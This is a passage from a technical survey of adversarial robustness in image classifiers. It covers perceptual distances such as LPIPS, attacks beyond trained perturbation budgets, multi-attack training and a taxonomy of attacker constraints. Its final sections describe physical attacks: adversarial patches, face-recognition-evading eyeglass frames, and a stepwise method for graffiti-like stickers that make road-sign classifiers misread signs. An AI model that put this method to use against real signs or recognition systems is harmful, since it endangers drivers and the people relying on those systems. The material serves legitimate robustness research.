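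Given a perfect classifier, we could define the distance between two images as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it gives them different labels. This distance is aligned, but it is useless for finding the classifier. In the example with pairs of numbers, an aligned distance would be 0 when the second numbers are both positive or both not positive, and 1 otherwise. Writing it down requires knowing the rule that assigns the classes.

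Alignment requires every picture of a frog to be closer to every other picture of a frog than to any picture of a deer, even if the two frogs differ in colour, pose and background. Adversarial training requires much less, because it only compares altered versions of the same image. The proof therefore rules out an easy way to find a perfect distance, but it doesn't rule out an imperfect distance that works better than a norm.

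### Learned perceptual distances

Some alternatives to norms produce the same kind of error. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM similarity score of 0.89 out of 1 between pictures of two different animals, but only 0.77 between one of those pictures and a noisy copy. The score for the horse picture and its slightly transformed copy was 0.36.

Learned distances do better. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used LPIPS, the measure that also serves in oracle-aligned adversarial training. A neural network processes both images, and the calculation rescales its responses in each layer so that large values and large layers don't dominate. It then joins the rescaled responses into one long list φ(x) for each image and takes the ℓ2 distance between the lists:

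$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2$$

To check LPIPS distance against human judgement, the study showed people pairs of images for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. It collected 14,000 answers for seven types of attack, each at three strengths. An attack's average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed it. Because this correlation is between averages, it doesn't establish that LPIPS is accurate for each individual image.

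Laidlaw and colleagues then replaced the norm in adversarial training with LPIPS, a method they called perceptual adversarial training. The attacker may change an image in any way that keeps its LPIPS distance from the original below a limit, and the network learns to give the changed image the original label. They tested the method on a 100-class subset of ImageNet against five attacks not used in training: ℓ∞ changes, ℓ2 changes, changes to the JPEG encoding, spatial warping and recolouring. In the table, an image counts toward the fourth column only if the network withstands all five attacks. The last column shows accuracy under an attack designed for the LPIPS limit.

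| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack | Accuracy under all five | Accuracy under LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Adversarial, LPIPS | 72.6% | 45.0% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

Training with a better distance makes a network more resistant to varied attacks, but somewhat lowers its clean accuracy and its resistance to ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, one network trained this way withstood all of four attacks on 27.8% of images, compared with 1.0% for ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training, but its clean accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 86.8%. Another kept 82.4% clean accuracy and scored 21.9% against the four attacks, about the same as the best network trained directly on all of them. Neither was secure within its own distance limit, where the LPIPS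 attack reduced accuracy to 9.8% for the first and 2.1% for the second.

An attacker can also lower the LPIPS distance by using changes that a norm measures poorly, such as slight warping. In *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019), attacks using noise alone and attacks combining noise with warping always succeeded, but the combined attacks had smaller LPIPS distances.

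Because LPIPS is the output of a neural network, an attacker can target it. *E-LPIPS* (2019) constructs pairs of images that look very different to people but are close under LPIPS. *R-LPIPS* (2023) produces the opposite error, using ℓ∞ changes of at most 0.05 to create large LPIPS distances between images with the same meaning. Both papers propose more resistant versions of the distance, which reduce the misalignment but don't remove it. Under E-LPIPS, which uses random transformations of the images, the attack could move an image only about a fifth as far in ℓ2 as it could under LPIPS.

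LPIPS also approximates how different two images look, which is not the same as whether their oracle labels differ. Laidlaw and colleagues calibrated their limits by asking whether people could see a difference, and they explicitly leave out visible changes that preserve the class, such as a conspicuous patch stuck onto an image. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can use those changes. Raising the LPIPS limit enough to include them would bring back the original dilemma, since the larger ball could also contain images of another class.

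### Whether 8/255 is safe on CIFAR-10

Addepalli and colleagues treat a perturbation of 8/255 as imperceptible on CIFAR-10 and therefore too small to change the oracle label. They support this with example images but give no count. Bartoldson and colleagues did count, starting with the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can process images, labelled the attacked versions, and the three people then labelled the clean versions.

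An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 10,000 test images were invalid, or 7.3%. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the judges chose the same wrong class. If other people would agree with them, ε*(x) is no more than 8/255 for these roughly 280 images, nearly 3% of the test set. The original label no longer fits the remaining invalid images, but they don't meet the definition of ε*(x) because they showed no clear object.

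The estimate that human accuracy levels off near 90% is less secure. The three people averaged about 64% on the 2,629 attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label all of the other 7,371, which gives 90.46% overall. Average accuracy on the attacked images was 25% lower than on the clean versions, which implies that the three people mislabelled at least a tenth of these images before the attack. The attack therefore explains only part of the gap between 90% and 100%. But it was designed to fool the network, and an attack designed to fool people might fool them more often.

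*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a later, informal test with a similar result. During a lecture at EPFL, a Swiss university, the audience saw images altered within 8/255, chose from a limited set of classes, and agreed with the label the attacker had aimed for. This is weaker evidence than free labelling would be, because people given a limited choice may pick the best option available even when an image doesn't look much like it.

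These findings are compatible with the example images that Addepalli and colleagues chose. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that images designed to fool an adversarially trained network are more likely to mislead people. A budget allows the same altered versions of a photograph for every network, but attacks on more robust networks are more likely to find the versions that have changed class. A budget that looks safe in tests of weak networks can therefore produce wrong labels in tests of stronger ones.

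Removing the invalid images from the benchmark, as Bartoldson and colleagues suggest, raises their network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%. The gap stays at about 17 percentage points, so wrong labels at 8/255 do not explain why the network does worse than people.

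## What happens when an attack exceeds the trained limit

A robust accuracy of 50% at 8/255 in ℓ∞ means that, for half of the test images, the network correctly labeled every altered version that the researchers' attacks produced within 8/255 of the original. It doesn't measure accuracy on versions farther away.

Such a score is empirical and applies only to the attacks that someone has run. A certificate guarantees robustness to every attack inside the ball, but not to attacks outside it. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) note in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that certified networks guarantee much less robustness than adversarially trained ones appear to have.

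*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) states this formally. Let S be the set of changes used in training and T the set the real attacker can use. If T lies inside S, the worst-case loss under T cannot exceed the worst-case loss under S, so training for S is enough. If T contains S and other changes as well, the paper calls the attacker unforeseen. The worst-case loss under T is then at least as high as under S, with no limit on how much higher it can be.

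A result in one norm also covers a small region in the others. A change with an ℓ2 size of at most 8/255, or 0.031, cannot alter any single value by more than 8/255, so it lies inside the ℓ∞ ball. But the usual ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which is 16 times as large and lets the attacker change one colour value by half its range.

### Accuracy at larger sizes

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls steeply but gradually past the trained limit. Addepalli and colleagues found that a network trained with PGD at 8/255 scored 49.0% under the GAMA attack at 8/255 and 15.8% at 16/255. Their TRADES network dropped from 49.6% to 19.3%. Dai and colleagues tested a similar network under AutoAttack, and its accuracy fell from 47.5% at 8/255 to 28.1% at 12/255.

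On MNIST there is reason to expect a more abrupt failure. Tramèr and Boneh looked inside a network trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and found that its first layer had learned threshold filters:

$$z = \max\big(0,\ \alpha\,(x-\varepsilon)\big)$$

Here x is a pixel value, α is a positive number and ε is the training budget. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0. An attack of size 0.3 can raise a black pixel to 0.3 at most, where the filter still outputs 0, so the change doesn't reach the rest of the network. An attack of size 0.4 can raise the pixel to 0.4, where the filter outputs 0.1α. The attacker can do this to every black pixel at once. The filter therefore protects the background completely up to the trained limit and begins to fail immediately beyond it.

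### True errors and changed labels

Benchmarks count an attack as successful whenever the network's answer differs from the label of the starting image. With an oversized attack on a picture of a frog, that can describe three different outcomes:

- A person still sees a frog. The network has made a true error.
- A person now sees a deer. If the network answers "deer", it is right, although the benchmark counts the answer as wrong.
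- A person sees no clear object. The image has no oracle label, so no answer is correct.

Adversarially trained networks make the last two outcomes more common because their gradients align with features that people perceive. Addepalli and colleagues take this finding from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues. At 32/255, the changes are easy to see and often flip the oracle label, so Addepalli and colleagues do not consider robustness at that size practically useful.

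*Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) reports a related effect in networks fitted to predict activity in human visual areas. Perturbations designed against ordinary networks often had little effect on other networks, while those designed against adversarially trained networks transferred better and altered the images in meaningful ways. The study measured effects on predicted brain responses, so it is only indirect evidence about the labels people would give.

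To reduce the number of changed labels, Addepalli and colleagues also tested at 16/255 with Square, an attack that uses random search instead of gradients. The PGD-trained network scored 26.5% under Square and 15.8% under GAMA, while TRADES scored 27.8% under Square and 19.3% under GAMA.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much of the decline is real, if we assume that the images made by Square all keep their oracle labels. Every success for Square is then a true error, so the PGD-trained network's accuracy on label-preserving changes at 16/255 is at most 26.5%. At least 23 of the 33 points it lost under GAMA between 8/255 and 16/255 are therefore true errors. The other 10 or so could be changed labels, images with no label, or true errors that Square missed. Square does miss some errors, since adding a second gradient-free attack, Ray-S, lowered the TRADES score from 27.8% to 26.2%.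 Most of the drop is real even if none of those 10 points are true errors, but the assumption about Square is based on example images, not on a count of human labels.

Low-contrast images change class at smaller perturbation budgets, so a failure on a high-contrast image is more likely to be a true error. Addepalli and colleagues also divided the test set by contrast and found that the advantage of oracle-aligned training over AWP grew as contrast increased. This suggests that oracle-aligned training, as intended, improves resistance to perturbations that do not change an image's true class.

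### Attacks in other norms

An attacker can also leave the ℓ∞ ball by concentrating the change in a few pixels, which can keep its ℓ1 or ℓ2 size modest. Robustness trained in one norm often carries over partly to others. For a wide network from the RobustBench leaderboard, trained with AWP at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, Addepalli and colleagues report an accuracy of 56.2% at that limit, 60.7% at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, and 37.3% at an ℓ1 limit of 5. Doubling the ℓ2 limit to 1 reduced its accuracy to 28.9%.

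Robustness can transfer between types of perturbation much better in one direction than in the other. Tramèr and Boneh trained one CIFAR-10 network against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 and another against ℓ1 changes of about 7.8. The ℓ∞ network withstood ℓ∞ attacks on 71.0% of images but both kinds of attack on only 16.4%, while the ℓ1 network withstood both on 53.1%.

The MNIST network with threshold filters did worse, scoring about 91% under ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.3 but 11.3% under ℓ2 attacks of size 2. The filters also explain this gap. Raising 25 black pixels to 0.4 has an ℓ2 size of √25 × 0.4 = 2 and gets all 25 past the threshold. Raising all 784 pixels by 0.3 has an ℓ2 size of 8.4, over four times as large, but every black pixel stays blocked.

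PGD overestimated this network's robustness in ℓ1 and ℓ2. Below the threshold the filter's output is flat, so its gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow, a problem called gradient masking. Gradient-free attacks, which use only the network's outputs, found the failures that PGD missed. Even training against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together did not remove the problem. The resulting network appeared to resist all three, but its accuracy was 52% once Tramèr and Boneh added gradient-free attacks. An empirical score can therefore be wrong even for a kind of attack that the developer trained against.

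An attack's name does not show whether it exceeds the trained limit. An ℓ1 limit caps the total change, which an attacker can concentrate on a few values or spread over many. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the ℓ1 limit and added a cap on the change to any single value. They tested three attacks on six combinations of dataset and undefended network. In all 18 cases, the attack kept at least 95% of its original success under some cap of 32/255 or lower, and in 11 of them under a cap of 8/255 or lower. The capped perturbations in those 11 cases also lie inside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255.

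An attacker has to account for the cap while computing an ℓ1 attack, because applying it afterward reduced success by up to 88 percentage points more. Results varied more across adversarially trained networks, and no single cap suited them all. ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks therefore overlap heavily on undefended networks, but an ℓ1 attacker has more reason to concentrate changes when a network resists spread-out ones.

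### Rotation, recolouring and simulated weather

Some changes are hard to describe with a norm. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that leading image classifiers fail on rotated and shifted images. Training on randomly rotated and shifted copies helped relatively little. Training on the worst rotation and shift, and combining the network's answers for several versions of the input, helped significantly more. Gradient methods could not reliably find the worst rotation, as they can the worst change in a norm ball. An attacker can instead try many rotations and shifts, because only three numbers define each combination, an angle and two distances.

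Tramèr and Boneh allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. An undefended network classified 5.9% of images correctly under the worst such change. A network adversarially trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255 scored about 9%, so the training gave almost no protection against rotations and shifts.

Recolouring changes every pixel by the same rule. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, compared the two kinds of change as follows, where x₁ to xₙ are the pixels:

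$$\text{Norm-bounded: } (x_1+\delta_1,\ \ldots,\ x_n+\delta_n) \qquad \text{Recolouring: } (f(x_1),\ \ldots,\ f(x_n))$$

A recolouring attack applies one function f to the colour of every pixel, which might turn every red pixel light red, whereas a norm-bounded attack chooses a separate change δ for each pixel. To build f, the attack lays a grid of points over the space of possible colours, chooses a new colour for each point, and interpolates between them. It limits how far any colour can shift and penalizes shifting similar colours in different directions. The image keeps its shapes and shading, so a fairly large change can look natural.

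This attack alone reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network to 3.0% accuracy. A TRADES network trained on ℓ∞ changes did much better:

| Attack on the TRADES network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Recolouring | 59.2% |
| ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 | 53.6% |
| Spatial warping | 26.6% |
| Recolouring and ℓ∞ changes | 22.0% |
| Recolouring, warping and ℓ∞ changes | 5.7% |

Robustness to ℓ∞ changes evidently carried over to recolouring, which also works pixel by pixel, and less so to warping, which moves pixels around. Combined attacks are a more serious problem. Recolouring is weaker than ℓ∞ noise, but together they remove more than half of the accuracy that the network keeps under either one. Laidlaw and Feizi prove for a simple case, in which f brightens or darkens the whole image, that combining the attacks produces images neither can produce alone.

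*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a broader test. It uses a 100-class subset of ImageNet and six attacks that developers are asked not to train on: ℓ1 changes, elastic warping, changes to the JPEG encoding, fog, snow, and striped patterns called Gabor noise. The attacker optimizes each one against the network, for example by choosing the brightness and direction of the snowflakes. The optimized snow was lighter than random heavy snowfall but fooled the network more effectively.

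Attacks of such different kinds have no common unit of size. Kang and colleagues therefore tested each attack A at six sizes and divided the network's accuracy by the best accuracy that adversarial training against A could achieve:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the accuracy of the tested network at size ε_k, and ATA is the accuracy of the best network trained on A. A score of 100 means the network does as well as one trained for this particular attack, not that it classifies every image correctly. The largest size is the one at which even the best network trained on A falls below 25% accuracy, or at which the images begin to confuse people, whichever comes first. This cap limits the number of images whose correct label changes. Testing several sizes matters because a network trained on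 ℓ2 changes seemed to resist small warps well, but its robustness did not extend to large ones.

Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks against eight attacks. These are some of the results for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 training:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ | Mean score against the six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
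| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Adversarial training in either norm gives much more protection against unfamiliar attacks than ordinary training. But increasing the ℓ∞ budget from 8/255 to 16/255 improved the ℓ∞ score and worsened the mean score on the six attacks. A developer who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would therefore have chosen the network that was weaker on average against the six. Kang and colleagues think that training at large budgets fits the network too closely to ℓ∞ changes. The best ℓ2 network did better overall, and it improved on the undefended network against every attack except fog. Its mean score was only about half of what training for each attack separately could reach.

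### Training against several kinds of attack

Training on more kinds of attack may not solve this problem. Tramèr and Boneh show why with a simple model that has one strong feature and many weak ones, the same model that explains why attacks on robust networks resemble other classes. If there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label, reversing all their means takes a change of 0.06 to each, which is 0.06 in ℓ∞ but 600 in ℓ1. Reversing the strong feature from +1 to −1 takes a change of 2 in both norms.

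A classifier that uses the strong feature therefore resists ℓ∞ changes of 0.06 but fails under an ℓ1 change of 2. A classifier that averages the weak features has the opposite problem. Tramèr and Boneh prove that in this model no classifier can have an average error below 50% across these two attacks, and always giving the same answer would do as well. They prove a similar, slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ changes and small rotations or shifts, because a shift can move the strong feature out of the position the classifier relies on. They do not claim that the conflict is unavoidable for real photographs, which are far more complex than this model.

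Their experiments found a milder conflict. For each training image, they ran every attack and trained on whichever result gave the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks scored 71.0% against them, and one trained only against ℓ1 attacks scored 66.2% against those. If the two goals did not conflict, a single network could withstand both attacks on 66.2% of images, but the jointly trained network did so on 61.1%. On MNIST, training on ℓ∞ changes and rotations gave 83.8%, compared with a possible 91.4%. Networks trained on several attacks reached 100% accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 training images, so they could fit all the attacks at once but did not generalize well to new images. Each added attack also makes training take more computation.

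These scores assume that the attacker picks one kind of change for each image. An attacker who mixes them, for example by using half of the rotation budget and half of the ℓ∞ budget, did better:

| Dataset and attacks trained on | Accuracy, attacker picks one | Accuracy, attacker mixes both |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotation | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

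Mixing two norms made the attack only slightly stronger, which fits Tramèr and Boneh's proof that it gives no advantage against a linear classifier. Mixing noise with rotation strengthened the attack much more.

Training on combinations of attacks has not solved the problem either. Laidlaw and Feizi trained a network on recolouring, warping and ℓ∞ changes combined, but the same combination still reduced its accuracy to 3.6%, below the 5.7% of the TRADES network trained on ℓ∞ changes alone. Kang and colleagues found that joint ℓ∞ and ℓ2 training took twice as much computation as ℓ2 training alone but raised the mean score on their six attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9.

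### When robustness carries over

Dai and colleagues asked under what conditions training on S protects against a larger set T. They split the network into a part h that turns an image into a list of features and a part that turns the features into an answer. The variation of h over a set of changes N is the greatest distance between the features of any two altered versions of the same image, averaged over images:

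$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2$$

If the features barely move under any change in T, the attacker has little ability to change the network's output. Dai and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss under T exceeds the worst-case loss under S by at most a constant times V(h,T). The constant depends on how sharply the loss and the second part of the network respond to their inputs.

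The developer cannot measure V(h,T) without knowing T. The bound becomes useful only if low variation on S guarantees low variation on T, which requires what Dai and colleagues call an expansion function s:

$$V(h,T)\le s\big(V(h,S)\big)$$

This function must rise steadily from s(0) = 0. No such function exists for ordinary training, where S contains only the unaltered image, so V(h,S) is always 0 while V(h,T) can be any size. Dai and colleagues prove that one exists for linear features and norm-bounded attacks, provided the features do not respond far more strongly to some directions than to others. They have no proof for neural networks.

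Dai and colleagues looked for a relationship between variation on S and variation on T in 15 adversarially trained networks, measured at 315 points during training. When S was an ℓ∞ ball of 8/255 and T a ball of 16/255, variation on T was at most 1.72 times variation on S. When S was an ℓ2 ball of 0.5 and T also included ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, the maximum rose to 16.12 times. A factor that large gives a weak guarantee, and these measurements do not cover attacks such as warping. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can be loose.

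The theory does suggest a training method, which is to add a penalty for variation on S. On CIFAR-10 they tested an 18-layer network trained at 8/255 in ℓ∞, with and without the penalty. In each row except the first, an image counts only if the network also withstands ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255:

| Attack | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 82.8% | 72.9% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 47.5% | 48.8% |
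| ℓ∞, 12/255 | 28.1% | 33.7% |
| ℓ2, 1 | 24.9% | 24.4% |
| Spatial warping | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Recolouring | 47.5% | 48.8% |
| All of these | 2.5% | 12.6% |

The penalty helped against larger ℓ∞ changes and warping, but not against ℓ2 changes. With or without the penalty, recolouring caused no failures beyond those that ℓ∞ attacks had already caused. A larger network without the penalty was slightly more accurate at the trained limit, at 49.9%, but withstood all the attacks on only 1.1% of images. The penalty raised the share of images on which the smaller network withstood all the attacks from 2.5% to 12.6%, but lowered its clean accuracy by ten points.

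## What an attacker must preserve when the change may be visible

A recoloured or rotated photograph can lie far outside the norm ball and still look ordinary. An attacker who does not need it to look ordinary can also cover part of the photograph or replace it entirely. The purpose of the attack limits what such an attacker can change. For example, a pirated film has to stay watchable, and a disguise has to get its wearer admitted. Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by limits of this kind instead of by distance from the original input.

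### Five constraints

The classification depends on who chooses the starting point and on what the finished input must satisfy.

| Constraint | Starting point | What the finished input must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | Given | A person cannot tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving | Given | It still shows the same content | Pirated broadcast |
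| Non-suspicious | Attacker's choice | It looks to a person like a real input | Disguise, with guards |
| Content-constrained | Attacker's choice | It carries a payload of some kind | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained | Attacker's choice | Nothing | Stolen phone |

Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get it past a program that looks for copies of the broadcast. The attacker cannot choose a different match, but can crop the picture, add a wide border or film a television screen. Viewers will notice these changes but won't mind, because they want the attack to succeed. Gilmer and colleagues add a case with the same constraint but neutral viewers. Someone posts compromising pictures of a particular person on social media, and the pictures have to get past a filter while still clearly showing that person.

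In the disguise example, a group of people who are all banned from a building want to get any one member inside. Cameras compare every face with a list of banned people. Guards at the door do not know the faces on the list, but they check that every face is visible and watch for odd behaviour. The attacker can use any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face, even if it looks nothing like the wearer. Without the guards, the attack becomes unconstrained, although the classifier and the goal are the same.

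A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition has no human observer to deceive. The thief still has to build something that works on the phone's camera and depth sensor, but Gilmer and colleagues treat such physical limits separately, because these limits depend on the attacker's tools and not on what the input must look like.

### When a larger change costs nothing

Allowing larger changes never makes it harder to fool the classifier, since every small change is still available. Any cost must therefore come from somewhere else. Suppose an attacker wants the classifier f to output B. The expected value of submitting an input x′ is roughly

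$$V(x') = P\big(f(x')=B\big)\cdot\big(1-r(x')\big)\cdot g(x')$$

where r(x′) is the chance that a person or a filter stops the attack, and g(x′) is what the attacker gains if it succeeds. The original input x and the budget ε do not appear in this formula. They matter only if r or g depends on the size of the change, so exceeding the budget costs nothing under three conditions:

- Nobody compares the input with an original. If someone does, r rises as x′ moves away from x.
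- No person or filter rejects odd inputs. If one does, r depends on how x′ looks by itself.
- The gain does not depend on what the input looks like. If it does, g falls once the change damages the content.

Suppose a small change fools the classifier 40% of the time and nobody notices it, while a large one fools it 99% of the time but a guard stops 70% of the people who try it. The attacker succeeds 40% of the time with the small change and about 30% of the time (0.99 × 0.30) with the large one. Without the guard, the large change succeeds 99% of the time.

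The stolen phone meets all three conditions. The boxing match does not, because the pirate gains nothing if viewers can no longer follow the fight. This limit on the attacker has little to do with ε. A thick border around the picture is a huge change in every norm but barely reduces the pirate's gain, while a much smaller change that hides the boxers would ruin the stream. The guards impose a different kind of limit, since they reject a face that looks fake, however close it is to the attacker's own.

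### When any input will do

An attacker who may submit anything and wants only the output B does not need to fool the classifier, because they can submit a genuine example of B. Someone who wants an image filter to answer "harmless" can upload a photograph of a teapot. No defence can or should prevent this, because the filter's answer is correct.

A meaningful contest therefore needs some remaining constraint. The attacker may have to preserve a payload, such as prohibited content that must pass a filter, or may lack access to a genuine B. A thief who had the phone's owner at hand could point the phone at them, so face recognition only has to resist thieves who don't. The attacker needs an input x′ with f(x′) = B whose oracle label is not B. The input may have no oracle label, because a meaningless pattern that unlocks the phone is as useful as a good mask.

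The banned group also has a payload, the person who has to get inside. Sending a friend who is not on the list would produce the output the group wants but would not get a banned person inside. If nobody is watching, though, a member of the group could hold up a photograph of a stranger. The classifier would correctly find that the face in the photograph is not on the list, and the member would get in. Gilmer and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it causes a labelling error. If there is an easier route that needs no error, they take that as a sign that the contest leaves out something important about the system's security.

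### Changing the background of a digit

Gilmer and colleagues tested visible changes on a strong defence, the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Many researchers had tried and failed to break it within that budget. The new attack had to keep the digit recognizable but could change the rest of the image by any amount. It treated every pixel brighter than 0.7, and every pixel within two steps of one, as foreground and the rest as background. Changing only the background reduced the network's accuracy to 0%.

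Tramèr and Boneh found threshold filters in a network of this kind, which suggests why the attack works, since it can raise a black pixel to 1. Training with a larger perturbation budget would not solve the problem, because a ball large enough to include these images would also contain images of other digits.

A second attack drew a line across the digit at a random angle and tried again if the network still answered correctly. It used no gradients, training data or knowledge of the network, yet it needed a median of only 6 tries to cause an error. If every line were equally likely to succeed, about one in nine would cause an error. Some of these errors may be debatable, since a line in the wrong place can make a 1 look like a 7. The background attack is less open to this objection because it leaves a margin around the digit. Separating an object from its background is unusually easy in MNIST,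 but Gilmer and colleagues point out that a motivated attacker could mark the background of a photograph by hand.

### The test-set attack

An attacker can also submit unaltered inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test-set attack. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to it because each made some errors on unaltered test images.

Adversarial training often makes this attack easier. Going by the clean accuracies on RobustBench, an attacker who submits random CIFAR-10 test images would need about 8 tries on average to find an error in the network of Mądry and colleagues and about 19 in the undefended one. (The two networks also differ in design, so the defence may not account for the whole gap.)

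The attack works only for someone who can use whichever error turns up. A troll who wants any offensive picture to appear on a website can try one after another, although the website can ban the troll after the first attempt. The pirate has only one boxing match to show. Gilmer and colleagues collected harmless real examples from people who had posted pictures that fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app for detecting hot dogs in photographs. The pictures showed a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. The people who took them presumably had no expertise in machine learning.

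Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defence that increases ordinary errors should count as making a system less secure unless its developers can justify the trade-off. In a separate passage of the paper, co-author Ian Goodfellow disagrees with part of this reasoning, arguing that the number of inputs a classifier gets wrong matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and use them against other networks. For example, the fast gradient sign method produces only one altered version of each image, and these versions are a tiny share of all possible inputs, but nearly all of the altered images fool an undefended network.

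Goodfellow would choose between networks by estimating how often attackers will be present. In an example from his earlier work, one defended network is a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time and use the attack that the developers assumed. This is a sensible way to compare clean and robust accuracy, but developers must know the attacker's methods to use it. A network chosen for its accuracy against small perturbations may be the worse choice if the real attackers draw lines on the image.

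### Patches

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) designed a brightly coloured sticker for attackers who do not mind being noticed. It makes an image classifier label a picture "toaster" wherever in the picture the sticker appears. The sticker can change the pixels it covers by any amount. A change from black to white is about 64 times the usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet.

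The attacker does not need to know which picture the sticker will appear in. Training looks for the patch p that gives the target label ŷ the highest average log-probability over many situations:

$$\hat{p}=\arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y}\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

The operator A pastes the patch into the image x at the location l, after the transformation t rotates and resizes it. The image, location and transformation are chosen at random, so the patch has to work against any background and from a range of angles.

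Brown and colleagues trained a single patch against five ImageNet networks and tested it at each size on 400 random images. They also trained a patch on four of the networks and tested it on the fifth, as an attacker without access to the target would have to do. Both kinds of patch produced the label "toaster" far more often than a photograph of a real toaster of the same size. In a physical test, one of the five networks labelled a table with a banana and a notebook "banana" with 97% confidence. After the patch was printed as a sticker and placed on the table, the network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

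Brown and colleagues argue that the patch works because ImageNet networks have to choose one label for each picture, even if it shows several things, so they learn to go by whatever stands out most. The patch stands out more than any real object. Brown and colleagues therefore expected a program that labels every object separately to report a toaster where the patch is and still label the banana correctly.

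The attack worked less well on a phone app that Brown and colleagues had not trained against. The app sometimes misread the printed sticker, but only if the sticker filled a large part of the picture. When they disguised the patch as a tie-dye pattern with a peace sign, it kept much of its effect. They argue that such disguises are often unnecessary, because many systems run without a person checking each input, and people who do see the sticker may take it for art.

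### Eyeglass frames

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a crime*, printed patterns on eyeglass frames that let the wearer avoid face recognition or pass as another person. Digital Trends reported that the frames covered about 6.5% of the pixels in the test images and prevented recognition every time. According to Motherboard, the frames succeeded 90% of the time against Face++, a commercial system, and a male researcher wearing a pair passed as the actress Milla Jovovich.

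The research focused mainly on white-box attacks but included some black-box tests. Each pair of glasses is made for a particular face, whereas a patch works in any scene.

Colourful glasses are visible but not obviously an attack, so they meet the non-suspicious constraint better than a mask does. But Gilmer and colleagues doubt that the glasses would help an impostor at a guarded entrance. If a guard compares the visitor with the photograph the system matched, the glasses fail, and the attacker would do better with a prosthetic disguise good enough to fool both the guard and the machine.

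### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked road signs with deliberately visible black and white stickers that resemble graffiti. People are used to seeing vandalized signs and tend to ignore them. A camera may fail to record a very faint pattern on a distant sign, so a physical attack has a minimum perturbation size as well as a maximum.

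The method works as follows:

1. Photograph the sign from many distances and angles, and add artificial variations in cropping, brightness and position.
2. Search for a change anywhere on the sign that produces the target label in all of these pictures. A penalty on the ℓ1 size concentrates the change in the places where the classifier is most vulnerable.
3. Choose a graffiti-like shape that covers those places and repeat the search within it. A second penalty rules out colours that a printer cannot reproduce.
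4. Print the result, cut it out and stick it on the sign.

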